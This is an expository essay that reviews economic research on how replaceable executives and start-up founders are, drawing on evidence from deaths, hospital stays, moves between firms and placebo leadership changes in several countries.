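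1. An executive of quality b adds b a year to the firm's profits. Applications arrive more often in thick markets, and the best possible applicant has quality B.
2. Replacing an executive who is still in the post costs C. Hiring someone after a death does not carry this cost, because the post is empty.
3. Replacing an executive of quality b with the best possible one is worth (B − b)/(r + δ), where r is the discount rate and δ is the rate at which executives die. The firm stops searching once this is no more than C, that is, once b is at least B − (r + δ)C.
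4. The number of applicants does not appear in that threshold. Firms in thin markets therefore end up with executives as good as those elsewhere, but need longer to find them.
5. After a death, a firm must decide whether to accept an applicant or leave the post empty and wait. If applicants are rare, waiting is expensive, so the firm accepts a weaker one.

As the model predicts, Sauvagnat and Schivardi found that firms in thin markets hired worse successors after a death, lost more profit, and replaced those successors more often. These successors were less likely to have a degree than the same firms' usual recruits, had less experience in the area, and were more likely to leave within three or four years. Longer vacancies do not seem to explain the difference in profits, since the number of executives recovered at about the same pace in both kinds of market.

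This is unusually direct evidence about replaceability. If the deaths hurt firms mainly because the executives' knowledge of the business was lost, firms in thick markets should have suffered too. They apparently suffered little, so most of the damage in thin markets probably came from the shortage of good successors. An executive who would be equally good at either job may be harder to replace at a chemical firm in Prato than at a textile firm in the same city.

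Firms in thick and thin markets may differ in other ways. Those in thick markets were younger and more profitable, and had more executives. The effect of an executive's death still differed between the two kinds of market when the two economists allowed for these characteristics and those of the person who died, and when they analysed the north of Italy and the rest of the country separately. Deaths of other office workers had no significant effect in either kind of market, which also makes it less likely that firms in thin markets are simply more fragile.

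It is less clear how many potential successors a firm needs nearby. When Sauvagnat and Schivardi assumed that the loss shrinks steadily with the logarithm of the number of executives in the market, their estimates implied

loss in percentage points = 3.36 − 0.46 × ln(number of executives).

This gives a loss of about 2.7 points in the median market, which has 4 executives, and about 0.7 points in a market with 340, which is larger than 99% of markets. The loss reaches zero only at almost 1,400 executives. But dividing the deaths into five groups by market size, without assuming a formula, shows significant losses only in the two groups with the smallest markets. A larger market may therefore stop reducing the loss well before it reaches 1,400 executives, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out small losses in the larger markets.

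Advance notice also seems to help, since a firm that knows about a departure can start looking for a successor early. In thin markets, profitability fell by about 0.5 points when an executive retired and recovered after two years, compared with a fall of about 2 points in the year of a death. But retiring executives may have become less valuable to their firms than those who died in mid-career, which would make notice look more useful than it is.

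### Founders of young firms

It is not obvious that a founder is harder to replace than a hired executive. Becker and Hvide give the example of a small restaurant, where someone else may be able to run the business just as well once the founder has chosen the location, menu and staff.

Becker and Hvide tested this with Norwegian firms set up between 1999 and 2007. The 2015 version of their study defined a founder as someone who initially owned more than half of the shares, and 205 such founders died before the end of 2010. A founder's death reduced the firm's survival by about 25% and doubled its risk of bankruptcy. The bankruptcy result matters because heirs might close a healthy firm they do not want to run, whereas a Norwegian bankruptcy is very unlikely to be voluntary. They had expected the surviving firms to recover after an initial shock, but found no sign of recovery four or five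 years later.

The published version of the research, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths. Small start-ups suffered mainly by closing, and larger ones by growing less, with sales about 60% lower on average. Employment seems to fall much less than sales. The first version found a fall of 60% in sales and about 17% in jobs, according to the press report *Entrepreneurs really do matter as study shows 60 percent sales drop* (2013). Becker and Hvide suggest that the founder had made the other employees more productive, which could explain why sales fell more than jobs.

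These firms are very small. VoxEU's *Do entrepreneurs matter?* reports that three quarters of the firms in the first version's database had no more than about four employees in their first year. The results for larger firms changed between versions. In 2015 Becker and Hvide found no effect among the largest fifth of firms, and weaker effects once a firm was more than seven years old. Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* reports that the final version shows a severe and persistent fall in sales even at start-ups more than eight years old. The final version is more reliable because it covers seven times as many deaths as the first, but it also counts anyone who initially owned at least 10% of the firm as a founder. The evidence that founders of very small firms are hard to replace is therefore more consistent than the evidence about larger start-ups.

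Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of founder and non-founder chief executives to find out whether firms suffered from losing the founder or from an abrupt change of leader. Any chief executive's death should disrupt a firm, but the losses were much larger when a founder died. Becker and Hvide conclude that founders contribute something special. This is plausible, but the two groups of firms may have differed in other ways. A young firm with an outside chief executive has already shown that it can work under someone other than its founder, and the founder may still be there to help after the outsider dies.

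The loss of a founder's work seems to hurt a firm more than the changes in ownership and bank lending that a founder's death can also cause. Monash Business School reports that the effect in Norway was smaller when the founder had only provided money. In Brazil, Medeiros (2021) found that a founder's death raised the probability that a start-up would default on its debt by 7 percentage points, and that the deaths of founders who were also managers accounted for most of the increase.

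A very young firm may find it hard to replace early employees as well as founders. In *Founding Teams and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2021) studied the premature deaths of founders and of employees who had joined American start-ups at the beginning. Their data include about 25,000 start-ups that lost such a person, according to *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. These firms were less likely to survive, grew less and became less productive, and the damage lasted. At small start-ups, employment, revenue and output per worker were lower after the death of either a founder or an important early employee. Choi and colleagues found that hiring replacements did not solve the problem.

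These results differ from those for Italian office workers, whose deaths made no measurable difference to their firms. The Italian firms were older and larger, with a median age of 14 years and a median of 37 employees. In a new firm with five people, one early employee may be the only person who knows a customer or how the product works. Large losses in start-ups therefore don't necessarily show that leadership is the scarce skill.

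Investors may still have good reason to replace a founder. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) studied start-ups with venture capital, money from investors who often influence who runs the firm. Start-ups that replaced a founder did worse on average, but investors may replace founders mostly at firms already in trouble. To separate the effect of replacement from the effect of existing trouble, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 American states' laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict employees from leaving for a competitor. These changes affected the supply of outside executives for reasons unrelated to any particular start-up. Replacing a founder appeared to improve performance when estimated this way.

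The two findings are compatible because founders die regardless of how well they run their firms, while investors choose which founders to replace and can find a successor first. Ewens and Marx's result applies most directly to founders whom investors would replace if they could find someone better.

### Why the losses differ so much

| Source | Who died | Firms | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
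| Bennedsen and colleagues | Chief executives | Danish limited companies | Return on assets down 1.7 points, recovering by the third year |
| Sauvagnat and Schivardi | Executives aged 60 or under | Italian companies in thin labour markets | Return on assets down 1.8 points over four years |
| Sauvagnat and Schivardi | Executives aged 60 or under | Italian companies in thick labour markets | No clear change |
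| *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* | Founders | Norwegian start-ups | More closures among small firms; sales down about 60% in larger ones |
| Jenter and colleagues | Chief executives, suddenly | Listed American companies | Return on assets down 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero |

The number of people lost also matters. The deaths in these studies usually took one person from a firm and left the supply of possible successors much the same. The Nazi regime's discriminatory laws, by contrast, forced managers of Jewish origin out of companies across Germany. A company could lose several managers at once, when other companies were also looking for replacements and the law excluded many of the best candidates. Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021) used these expulsions to study how managers affect firms and, as Sauvagnat and Schivardi report, found that managers' education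 was particularly important for performance. Losses under those conditions can show that a group of managers was valuable, but not that any one of them would have been irreplaceable in normal times.

The large losses in young firms seem hard to reconcile with the average near zero at listed American companies. Chance may explain a little of the difference, because Jenter and colleagues could follow only about 140 firms after a sudden death, which makes their average less precise than the Danish one. Firm size alone does not adequately explain the difference, since Bennedsen and colleagues found losses at both large and small Danish firms.

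The availability of successors probably explains more. A listed company usually has several senior managers who could take over, and can recruit from a wider area if none is suitable. A start-up with four employees may have nobody else who can do the founder's job, and little to offer an outsider. Its founder is also likely to be at the stage when the firm depends on them most. By contrast, half of the chief executives in Jenter and colleagues' sample were over 62, and in Denmark, too, losing an older chief executive did no significant harm.

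The average for listed companies combines large losses at some firms with large gains at others, probably those where an entrenched leader had stayed too long. Ewens and Marx's results suggest that some start-ups would also do better without their founder, but in Norway there were evidently too few of these to offset the losses at the other start-ups.

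## What happens when a chief executive is in hospital

A chief executive who spends a week in hospital usually keeps the job, but for a time the firm gets much less of that person's work. A fall in profits that year would suggest that the leader's work matters, but not that nobody else could do it. The same is true of the falls in profits after the death of a chief executive's relative.

In 2020 Bennedsen and two colleagues, who had earlier studied deaths among Danish chief executives and their relatives, published a study of chief executives' hospital stays, covering 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. Danish companies must tell the government who their chief executive is, and a national register records the length and diagnosis of each hospital stay, so the economists could link each chief executive's stays to the firm's accounts.

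Hospital stays are also far more common than deaths. In *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2012), an earlier draft of the study with 8,798 firms, the chief executive spent at least a day in hospital in 6.5% of firm-years (one firm in one year) and died in 0.2%.

### Comparing leaders with themselves

The calculation rests on an equation of this form:

return on assets = usual level for this firm under this leader + effect of the year + b × days in hospital + other influences.

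The researchers estimate the usual level separately for each pairing of a firm and a chief executive. This level accounts for whatever stays the same about the two, such as a strong brand or a talented leader. The number b is the change in return on assets for each day the chief executive spends in hospital, and the researchers estimate it only by comparing years in which the same person ran the same firm. The other influences include the firm's size and the profitability of its industry.

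Bennedsen and colleagues report that a firm's return on assets falls by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of average profitability, when its chief executive is in hospital for ten days. As in the studies of deaths, the calculation allows for what happened at other firms in the same year.

People who have been in hospital usually stay off work for much longer than the stay itself. Bennedsen and colleagues found that Danish employees with no hospital stay were absent for an average of 7 days a year, while those who spent four to six days in hospital were absent for 39. Chief executives may go back sooner than their employees, or work from home, but a short stay probably still means several weeks of reduced work. That could help explain the 5.8% loss, which would be hard to believe if the leader had been away only for the ten days in hospital, less than 3% of a year.

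### Short stays and long ones

INSEAD, where Bennedsen was a professor, reported in a press release that stays of five to seven days reduced profitability by 7% in the year of the illness, and stays of ten days or more reduced return on assets by one percentage point. The one-point drop is twice the 0.5 points above, probably because the smaller figure is for a stay of exactly ten days, calculated as if every day did equal harm, while the larger one is an average that includes stays of several weeks.

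The 2012 draft gives the average return on assets for each length of stay.

| Days in hospital that year | Firm-years | Return on assets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71,411 | 9.4% |
| 1 | 1,921 | 9.6% |
| 2–4 | 1,441 | 9.7% |
| 5–9 | 846 | 8.3% |
| 10–19 | 478 | 7.7% |
| 20 or more | 257 | 7.9% |

Stays of up to four days seem to do no harm. Bennedsen and colleagues compared each leader with the same leader in other years and estimated that stays of at least five days lowered return on assets by 0.72 points, and stays of at least ten days by 1.12 points. The draft's equation compares these stays with shorter ones, after which firms did slightly better than usual, perhaps by chance. Compared with years without any stay, the falls are smaller, at about 0.4 and 0.9 points.

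The firms did not make up the loss afterwards. In the draft, profits were still lower in the year after the stay, by roughly half as much, and there was no clear effect in the second year. A ten-day stay also reduced sales by about 0.6% and cut asset growth, which averaged 5.3% a year, by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points. In the published study, investment and asset growth also fall, and financial distress becomes more likely.

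### Does bad business make leaders ill?

Worry about a failing company could put its chief executive in hospital, and the illness would then appear to have caused the poor results. Bennedsen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only illnesses that medical researchers do not consider stress-related, and still found the effect. If business trouble were making chief executives ill, a firm's current performance should also predict whether its chief executive would later be in hospital, but they found that it did not.

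Leaders might also put off an operation until business is slow. To rule this out, the economists looked only at the deadliest diseases, since few people would wait to have these treated, and found similar results.

The length of the stay is a harder problem, because the leader of a thriving company may hurry back to work. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore used the diagnosis to predict how serious each stay would be, based on the share of all Danish patients with the same condition who have long stays. How long other patients stay doesn't depend on how the leader's company is doing. Conditions differ a lot. Among the chief executives in the draft, a third of stays for tumours lasted at least ten days, compared with 8% of those for diseases of the urinary and reproductive organs. Estimated this way, the harm per day was about two and a half times as large, though the draft's estimate is imprecise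 and only marginally significant. It may be larger because conditions that require long stays also leave people weak for months afterwards.

Medical bills can explain little of the fall in profits, since the Danish state pays for more than 95% of hospital spending, and such bills would not reduce a firm's sales. Together, these checks are good evidence that the chief executive's illness caused most of the fall.

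### Other managers matter too

In the published study, Bennedsen and colleagues estimate that another senior manager's hospital stay has about half the effect of a chief executive's. That effect is not negligible, yet they describe chief executives as unique because other senior managers' stays do not have similar effects.

In the draft, return on assets fell by 0.04 points for each day that a chief executive spent in hospital and by 0.02 points for each day that another senior manager did, though the second figure was not statistically significant. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the difference between them, 0.02 points, is about the same as its standard error (the typical size of the error in such an estimate). So the draft does not clearly show that chief executives matter more than other senior managers. The economists also picked the other manager at random for each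 firm and year, and the firm's second most important person might well matter more.

Absenteeism among ordinary employees also reduced productivity and operating returns, particularly in medium-sized and large firms, in earlier research cited by *Employee health and firm performance* (2025), a Danish study. Leaders may influence some of this absenteeism. In *Public Sector Leadership* (2019), Bennedsen, Tsoutsoura and Wolfenzon found that a leader's hospital stay in the Danish public sector affected how often employees were absent, which the paper uses as a measure of effort.

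### An absence is different from a replacement

Bennedsen and colleagues found no unusual hiring or firing of senior managers around the hospital stays. They welcome this because it means their estimate reflects the leader's absence and not the firm's response to it. But it is a serious limitation for judging whether a leader is indispensable, because the post was left partly empty instead of going to a successor.

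Two invented firms show how far apart the answers can be. Each earns 100 a day with its leader at work.

| | Firm C | Firm D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily earnings while the leader is away for a month | 80 | 99 |
| Daily earnings under a permanent successor | 98 | 85 |
| Loss from a 30-day absence | 600 | 30 |
| Daily loss after a replacement | 2 | 15 |

At Firm C somebody has to make decisions every day, but many people could do it. At Firm D the staff can follow the leader's plans for a month, and struggle only when they need new ones. A study of hospital stays would make Firm C's leader look far more important, although Firm D's leader is harder to replace. Withdrawing an AI system for a trial period could mislead its owners in the same way.

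A hospital stay probably overstates how indispensable a chief executive is. Deputies who expect the leader back within weeks may postpone large decisions that a permanent successor could make at once. The leader may also return too early and decide badly while still unwell. If so, part of the measured loss comes from keeping a sick person in charge, and replacing the leader would end it. Jenter and colleagues found that share prices rose when leaders who had been ill for some time died or resigned, which fits this explanation.

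But the effect of a hospital stay can also understate what a firm would lose if its chief executive left for good. Leaders can often give instructions from bed, and customers and lenders who trust them will usually wait for them to return. A successor's bad strategy might take years to show in the accounts, and nobody chooses a new strategy during a short illness.

The Danish studies of deaths and of hospital stays suggest that, on average, the overstatement is larger. Suppose a stay of ten days or more keeps a chief executive from working for about two months and lowers the firm's return on assets by one point. At that rate, a full year with nobody doing the job would lower it by about six points. Return on assets fell by only 1.7 points after a chief executive's death, so successors apparently made up most of the loss. The calculation is rough because the two studies cover different firms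 and years, and the two-month absence is a guess.

The published study found larger effects for younger and better-educated leaders, in family firms, in firms without a board, in growing businesses and in industries with highly educated employees. The result for growing businesses is less settled than the others. In the draft, profitability fell by about the same amount per day in fast-growing and slow-growing industries, but sales and investment fell reliably only in the fast-growing ones.

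The results for family firms and firms without a board may reflect how a firm divides authority as much as the leader's talent. If only one person may sign contracts or approve spending, work stops when that person is ill, even if their judgement is ordinary. Owners can change this by letting someone else decide, without having to find another leader of equal ability.

### Health, appointments and departures in Sweden

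Most illnesses don't put a chief executive in hospital. *CEO Health* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and Tåg, 2020) uses Swedish records of hospital visits, specialist care and prescriptions from 2006 to 2015 for about four million people, 40,000 of whom served as chief executives. It combines 18 categories of physical illness and four of mental illness into a health index that predicts each person's days of sick leave. The population as a whole had 57% more predicted sick days than the chief executives.

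Healthier people were more likely to become chief executives. A difference of one standard deviation in the health index was associated with a 19% difference in the rate at which people first got the job, almost as much as the same difference in cognitive ability. The size of this effect is uncertain. *CEO Health and Corporate Governance* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and Tåg, 2020), an earlier draft that covered 25,000 chief executives, estimated it at 46%. The job did not seem to affect health. Executives promoted to chief executive stayed about as healthy as colleagues at the same firm who had been in contention for the post.

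Chief executives in poor health, especially poor mental health, were more likely to leave, even after allowing for the firm's performance. Health at the time of appointment also predicted departures. In the 2012 draft of the Danish study, a ten-day hospital stay raised the chance of a change of leader in the following year by about 15%, from a base of 4%. Some of these leaders probably chose to go, so the figures don't show how often boards decided they could do without them. The fall in profits was virtually the same when Bennedsen and colleagues left out the firms that changed leader after a stay.

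The Swedish evidence on profits is weaker than the Danish. Keloharju and colleagues found that only mental health was significantly linked to performance, and the link came from smaller firms, where a deterioration of one standard deviation went with 6% lower performance. They caution that most of their results are associations. Unlike Bennedsen and colleagues, they could not isolate sudden illnesses, and a struggling business may well harm its leader's mental health. They also suggest that the total cost of chief executives' ill health may be smaller than the Danish results imply, because few leaders become ill enough to need hospital treatment. But the results may miss part of that cost if the leaders whose illness would have hurt their firms most are the ones who leave.

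### From medium-sized firms to large corporations

INSEAD calls the Danish companies small and medium-sized enterprises. In the 2012 draft, their sales averaged about $25 million a year, and a firm qualified if it had 20 employees, $5 million in assets and $10 million in sales in at least one year. A company of that size may have only a few people who can make important decisions. In a multinational, division heads and a finance chief run large parts of the business every day, so a few weeks without the chief executive should do proportionally less harm.

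The Swedish results are similar, since neither mental nor physical illness had a statistically significant link with performance at larger firms. But Keloharju and colleagues included companies with as few as five employees, so their larger firms are not necessarily large corporations. The draft of their study, which covered only firms with more than ten employees and a second executive, found no significant link between health and performance at all. It did find that firms whose leaders were in worse health made fewer acquisitions and opened fewer plants, decisions that may take years to affect profits.

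A chief executive's effect may depend on the country as well as the size of the firm. Diamond (2026), in an excerpt from a book that draws on natural experiments such as hospital stays, argues that an ambitious executive can make more difference in the United States than in Europe or Japan, and more at a perfume company than at a public utility. If he is right, the Danish figures could be too low for some American companies.

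Share prices provide some evidence for listed companies. Keloharju and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Holland and Lel, who found that a company's value fell when its chief executive's health problems became public. Jenter and colleagues found no clear fall at such news, but their sample included only leaders who later died in office or resigned. Even a clear fall would be hard to interpret, because investors have to allow for both weeks of absence and the chance that the chief executive will soon be replaced.

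## What executives who change firms reveal

Executives who have worked at more than one company offer a way to test whether one chief executive does the job better than another would, which hospital stays cannot show. Suppose Firm E usually earns 8% on its assets but earned 11% while a certain executive ran it. She then moved to Firm F, which usually earns 5%, and it earned 8% under her. Both firms did 3 percentage points better under her than under other people, so she is a more likely explanation than anything peculiar to either firm. If she had run Firm E for the whole period, nobody could tell from its accounts whether she or the firm was responsible for the 11%.

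### The regression

The best-known study of this kind is by Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*. They estimated an equation of this form for each of a firm's policies and for its profitability:

y(i, t) = α(t) + γ(i) + β × X(i, t) + λ(CEO) + λ(CFO) + λ(other) + ε(i, t).

- y(i, t) is the result to be explained, such as the return on assets of firm i in year t.
- α(t) is the effect of the year, which all firms share.
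- γ(i) is the firm's own usual level, whoever runs it.
- X(i, t) stands for things about the firm that change over time, such as its size, and β for their influence.
- The three λ terms are the manager fixed effects. Each is the constant difference associated with one particular person, wherever that person works. The three groups are chief executives, chief financial officers (CFOs) and other senior managers, according to the last job in which the data show them.
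- ε(i, t) is everything else, including luck.

The equation estimates a single effect for each manager across all the firms they worked at. If Firm F had gone on earning 5% under the new executive, her estimated effect would have been about 1.5 points, the average of 3 points at Firm E and zero at Firm F. A manager fixed effect therefore doesn't by itself prove that a manager's effect carried over from one firm to the other, and researchers have to test that separately.

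Bertrand and Schoar took their executives from lists of the leaders of the 800 largest American firms from 1969 to 1999 and the five best-paid executives at each of 1,500 publicly traded firms from 1992 to 1999. They kept a firm only if at least one of its executives also appeared at another firm and spent at least three years at each, which gave that person time to affect both. This left about 600 firms and just over 500 managers, who stayed at each firm for a little over five years on average. Only 117 moved from one chief executive post to another. Almost two thirds of those moved to a different industry, which makes it less likely that good times in one industry explain their results at both firms.

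### How much the managers explained

Bertrand and Schoar measured how much of the variation in each policy their equation explained before and after they added the managers to it. The figures below are adjusted R², the share of variation explained, with a deduction for the number of terms in the equation.

| | Without managers | Adding chief executives | Adding all managers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
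| Capital investment | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% |
| Debt | 39% | 39% | 41% |
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Overheads as a share of sales | 46% | 83% | 83% |
| Return on assets | 72% | 74% | 77% |

Chief executives on their own added only 2 points for return on assets and nothing for debt. Managers below them, especially division heads and chief operating officers, accounted for most of the improvement for acquisitions. So even taken at face value, much of what these figures show is differences among senior managers in general rather than among chief executives.

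Managers at the 75th percentile raised return on assets by an estimated 3 percentage points or so, and those at the 25th percentile lowered it by about as much, in firms where the average return was 16%. Managers with better estimated effects on performance were also better paid. Those who made many acquisitions tended to have worse effects on performance.

Bertrand and Schoar compared each manager's unexplained results at the two firms to see whether these differences followed managers to their next job. An extra point of return on assets at the first firm went with an extra 0.31 points at the second. For cash holdings, the figure was 0.74. They then repeated the comparison as if each manager had joined the second firm three years earlier than they did. The link fell almost to zero, at 0.02 for return on assets and 0.05 for cash, so the second firm had generally not begun to change before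 the manager arrived.

### Why a move is not an experiment

A board that plans to buy other companies may hire someone who has done so before. The firm will then make acquisitions under a manager known for acquisitions, though it might have made the same ones under anybody. The timing test only partly addresses this problem because, as Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge, a board may wait for the new manager before it starts buying. They wanted to see whether policies change systematically with the people in charge, and they say they are not estimating the causal effect of managers, since firms never hire top executives at random.

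Besides objecting to the lack of randomness, Fee and colleagues argue that the usual significance test, the F-test, is inappropriate for detecting managers' styles. The F-test estimates how likely manager effects this large, taken together, would be if no manager made any difference. For most policies, Bertrand and Schoar's tests rejected the hypothesis that no manager made any difference, often overwhelmingly.

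Such a test can mistake a run of good or bad years for the effect of a chief executive. Suppose a firm's return on assets averages 10% over twenty years, but changes in demand make it alternate between five good years at about 13% and five bad years at about 7%. Four chief executives happen to serve five years each, one in each phase. Results hardly vary within each term but differ by 6 points from one term to the next. A researcher who treats every year as a fresh draw of luck will conclude with near certainty that the leaders differ, although none of them had any influence. Real terms rarely match the business cycle so neatly, but good and bad years do come in runs, so any block of consecutive years will tend to differ from the firm's long-run average.

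To address this problem, Bertrand and Schoar allowed for related errors within each firm. They also repeated the analysis with a single average for each manager at each firm and got similar results. But those corrections may not have been enough. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, tried to reproduce the 2003 results and generally got weaker ones. When they then randomly assigned managers to firms where those managers had never worked, the results were about as strong as those from the real careers.

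The added explanatory power in the table above is therefore very weak evidence that managers have a style, since the method apparently produces much the same numbers when the managers are irrelevant. This doesn't prove that they have none. The problem also affects other research, because the same design has been used to study executives' influence on pay, tax avoidance and, in Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, a firm's exposure to market-wide risk.

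The link between a manager's results at two firms is harder to dismiss in this way, because a run of good years at one company doesn't usually predict a run at another. The studies disagree here. Fee and colleagues conclude that managers do not carry their styles from one employer to the next. According to Jenter and colleagues, Fee and colleagues could not reproduce Bertrand and Schoar's result with a larger sample. Given that larger sample and a weaker replication by other researchers, the case for a large effect that managers carry between firms looks poor, though the studies could easily have missed a small one.

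### The deaths that changed little

Fee and colleagues also tested for the effect of individual leaders without using moves between firms. If leaders have their own styles, a firm that unexpectedly loses one and appoints another should change its policies more than usual, in either direction. Their data on American listed firms include 109 chief executives who died. The working paper that Small posted covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007 and added departures for ill health and, in some tests, ordinary retirements. After these changes, the three economists found no significant abnormal change in asset growth, investment, debt or profitability, which they called surprising.

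Jenter and colleagues reply that gains and losses cancel out in the average, but Fee and colleagues had also examined the spread. In the published version of their paper, Fee and colleagues report that changes in firm policy varied no more than usual after departures with outside causes.

A better explanation for the disagreement may be that Fee and colleagues combined sudden deaths with deaths after an illness, while Jenter and colleagues separated them. After sudden deaths, Jenter and colleagues found unusually large changes in profits, sales growth, dividends and cash holdings. After deaths that followed an illness, they found no unusual spread in performance and a mixture of wide and narrow spreads in policies. A firm with a dying leader may have started to change months before the death, so comparing the years before and after it would miss part of the effect. Combining the two kinds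 of death could then hide what happens after the sudden ones. Even so, the effect is fragile enough to disappear in a sample of 109.

### English hospitals

English public hospitals are a fairer test of the method than American corporations, because their chief executives often moved between hospitals that did much the same work. *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019) covers these hospitals from 2000 to 2013. The hospitals are large, with 4,500 employees on average. Since reforms that began in the late 1980s, each hospital's board has selected and paid its own chief executive, who risks dismissal for missing the government's main targets.

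The hospitals' boards evidently thought some chief executives were worth more than others. Janke and colleagues separated the part of pay that stays with an executive who changes hospitals from the part that depends on the hospital. In the first part, the gap between executives at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 12% of average pay.

They then looked for a similar pattern in the hospitals' inputs, treatment, clinical and financial results, and staff satisfaction. When a hospital did unusually well or badly on some measure under one chief executive, that person's next hospital typically did not. The chief executives' fixed effects were jointly significant, which on its own would suggest that leaders mattered, but Janke and colleagues concluded that most of these effects belonged to a particular hospital in a particular period. They reached the same conclusion when they compared hospitals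 that changed chief executive with similar ones that did not. *The role of top managers in the public sector* (2024), a later version of the study, also reaches it.

Janke and colleagues found that sending good chief executives to the health service's worst hospitals, which could make them look ordinary, did not explain the result. They found some evidence for two other explanations. The chief executives who moved tended to stay only briefly, perhaps too briefly to change much, and some did better in certain kinds of hospital than in others. Boards may therefore have overestimated how much a new leader can do in a short time, or how well the same leader can do in different kinds of hospital.

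A leader's effect is also hard to detect in a hospital, because ministers set many of the goals, national bodies fix the pay of doctors and most other staff, and senior doctors make many of the decisions that affect patients. The result is a good reason to doubt that rotating chief executives will rescue failing hospitals, but it is weaker evidence about a company whose leader can close a division or enter a new market.

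### Short careers exaggerate the differences

The brevity of executive careers causes a further problem. A leader's estimated effect is an average over a few years, and luck does not cancel out in a few years. If luck is independent from year to year,

variance of estimated effects = variance of true effects + (variance of yearly luck ÷ years observed).

If a group of chief executives all had the same effect on their firms, and return on assets varied by luck with a standard deviation of 6 points a year, their estimated effects after four years would have a standard deviation of 6 ÷ √4, or 3 points. A quarter of them would seem to have raised returns by 2 points or more, and another quarter to have lowered them by as much. Sixteen years of data would halve this spread, but few chief executives stay that long. When good and bad years come in runs, the false differences shrink even more slowly.

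This problem is worse when few executives change firms. Estimating an executive's effect on a firm requires an estimate of how the firm performs under other people, which may also be based on only a few years of results. If the estimate of the firm's usual performance is too low, the executive's effect will be too high by the same amount, and vice versa. If Firm E's usual return is really 10% and not 8%, the executive who earned 11% there added 1 point instead of 3. Comparisons between leaders at different companies rely on people who have moved between firms, so a comparison may depend on one person's few years at each. *A Random-Effects Model Reveals Strong Positive Sorting in CEO Labor Markets* (2026) also identifies short careers and sparse moves as the difficulty with using fixed effects to measure leaders' quality.

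Bertrand and Schoar's own figures allow a rough correction for luck. A manager's advantage at the first firm shrank to 0.31 of its size at the second. If luck mattered equally at both firms, lasting differences between managers account for about 31% of the variance in their results at a single firm, and about 47% of the variance in their average results across both. The true spread of managers' effects would then be roughly 70% of the measured spread (the square root of 0.47), and managers at the 25th and 75th percentiles would have effects closer to ±2 points than ±3. If Fee and colleagues are right that nothing carries over between firms, even ±2 is too high.

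### Real and fake changes in Hungary

Another way to deal with luck is to measure how large an effect it produces when the leader has not changed. Koren, Orban and colleagues (2025) did this in *CEOs and Firm Performance*, using records of every firm and chief executive in Hungary from 1992 to 2022. They assigned fake leadership changes at random dates to firms that had kept the same chief executive, then compared these with the real changes.

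A hypothetical example shows why this helps. A researcher compares average productivity in the four years before and after each change of leader, and calls the new leader "better" if it rose and "worse" if it fell. Suppose yearly luck in productivity has a standard deviation of 10%. Even if all leaders are identical, the "better" ones will appear to have raised productivity by 5.6% on average, because the researcher has sorted the firms by their luck. Fake changes sorted in the same way also show a gain of 5.6%, so subtracting it correctly leaves no effect of leaders. If the real changes had shown a gain of 8%, the gain from the fake changes would have been 70% as large.

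After this kind of correction, Koren and colleagues estimate that a chief executive who is better than the previous one raises the firm's performance by 3%, and a worse one lowers it by 2%. These effects are modest, but they can matter for profit. A firm with sales of 100 and costs of 92 makes a profit of 8. If it produced and sold 3% more at the same cost, its profit would be 11, over a third higher. But if better and worse successors were equally common, the average change of leader would raise performance by only half a per cent.

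Comparing real changes of chief executive with fake ones removes the effect of luck, but the real changes still do not happen at random. An owner may appoint a new chief executive just as the firm buys new machines or finds a large customer, whereas a randomly dated fake change would coincide with such an event only by chance. Koren and colleagues try to account for this with a model that separates owners' strategic decisions from chief executives' operating decisions. Their estimates depend on that division being accurate, but in a small firm the owner and the chief executive may well be the same person.

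Other Hungarian evidence suggests that some successors make a much larger difference. *Expatriate Managers* (2024) covers Hungarian companies whose new foreign owners replaced the chief executive, some with an expatriate and others with a local. Under expatriates, productivity grew by 13% and sales by 95%. Because foreigners had bought all of these companies and replaced their leaders, the simplest objection, that foreigners buy promising firms, doesn't apply. But an owner who sends an expatriate may also have larger plans for the company, including access to customers elsewhere, so the productivity gain may not all be due to the new chief executive.

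### Ability and fit

A manager fixed effect measures only what a person brings to every firm. An executive might be excellent at one company and poor at another, as in this invented example, with figures in points of return on assets.

| | Firm G | Firm H |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive 1 | +4 | −4 |
| Executive 2 | −4 | +4 |

If both executives spend equal time at both firms, each gets a fixed effect of zero, even though replacing Executive 1 with Executive 2 at Firm G would lower its performance by 8 points. A researcher might wrongly conclude from the zeros that it makes no difference who is in charge. Evidence that executives' results do not carry over to their next employer therefore counts against large differences in general ability, but leaves open whether the fit between a leader and a firm matters.

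Bandiera, Hansen and colleagues (2017), in *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, used the diaries of 1,114 chief executives in six countries to study how well executives fit their firms. An algorithm sorted the executives into two types by how they spent their time. "Leaders" mostly held high-level meetings that brought several parts of the firm together, while "managers" mostly met people one at a time about core operations. Firms with leaders were more productive on average, but only after the leader had arrived, which makes it less likely that high productivity led chief executives to hold more high-level meetings. Bandiera and colleagues interpret the two types as suited to different firms, rather than one being better than the other, and estimate that 17% of the chief executives were at the wrong type of firm.

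Dahlstrand, László and colleagues (2025), in *CEO-Firm Matches and Productivity in 42 Countries*, extended this to 4,800 manufacturing firms in countries with average incomes from $4,000 to $45,000 a year. Poorer countries had fewer leaders, which Dahlstrand and colleagues link to fewer training opportunities. Even where suitable leaders existed, they often did not run the firms that would have gained most from them. A mismatch could lower a firm's productivity by up to 20%.

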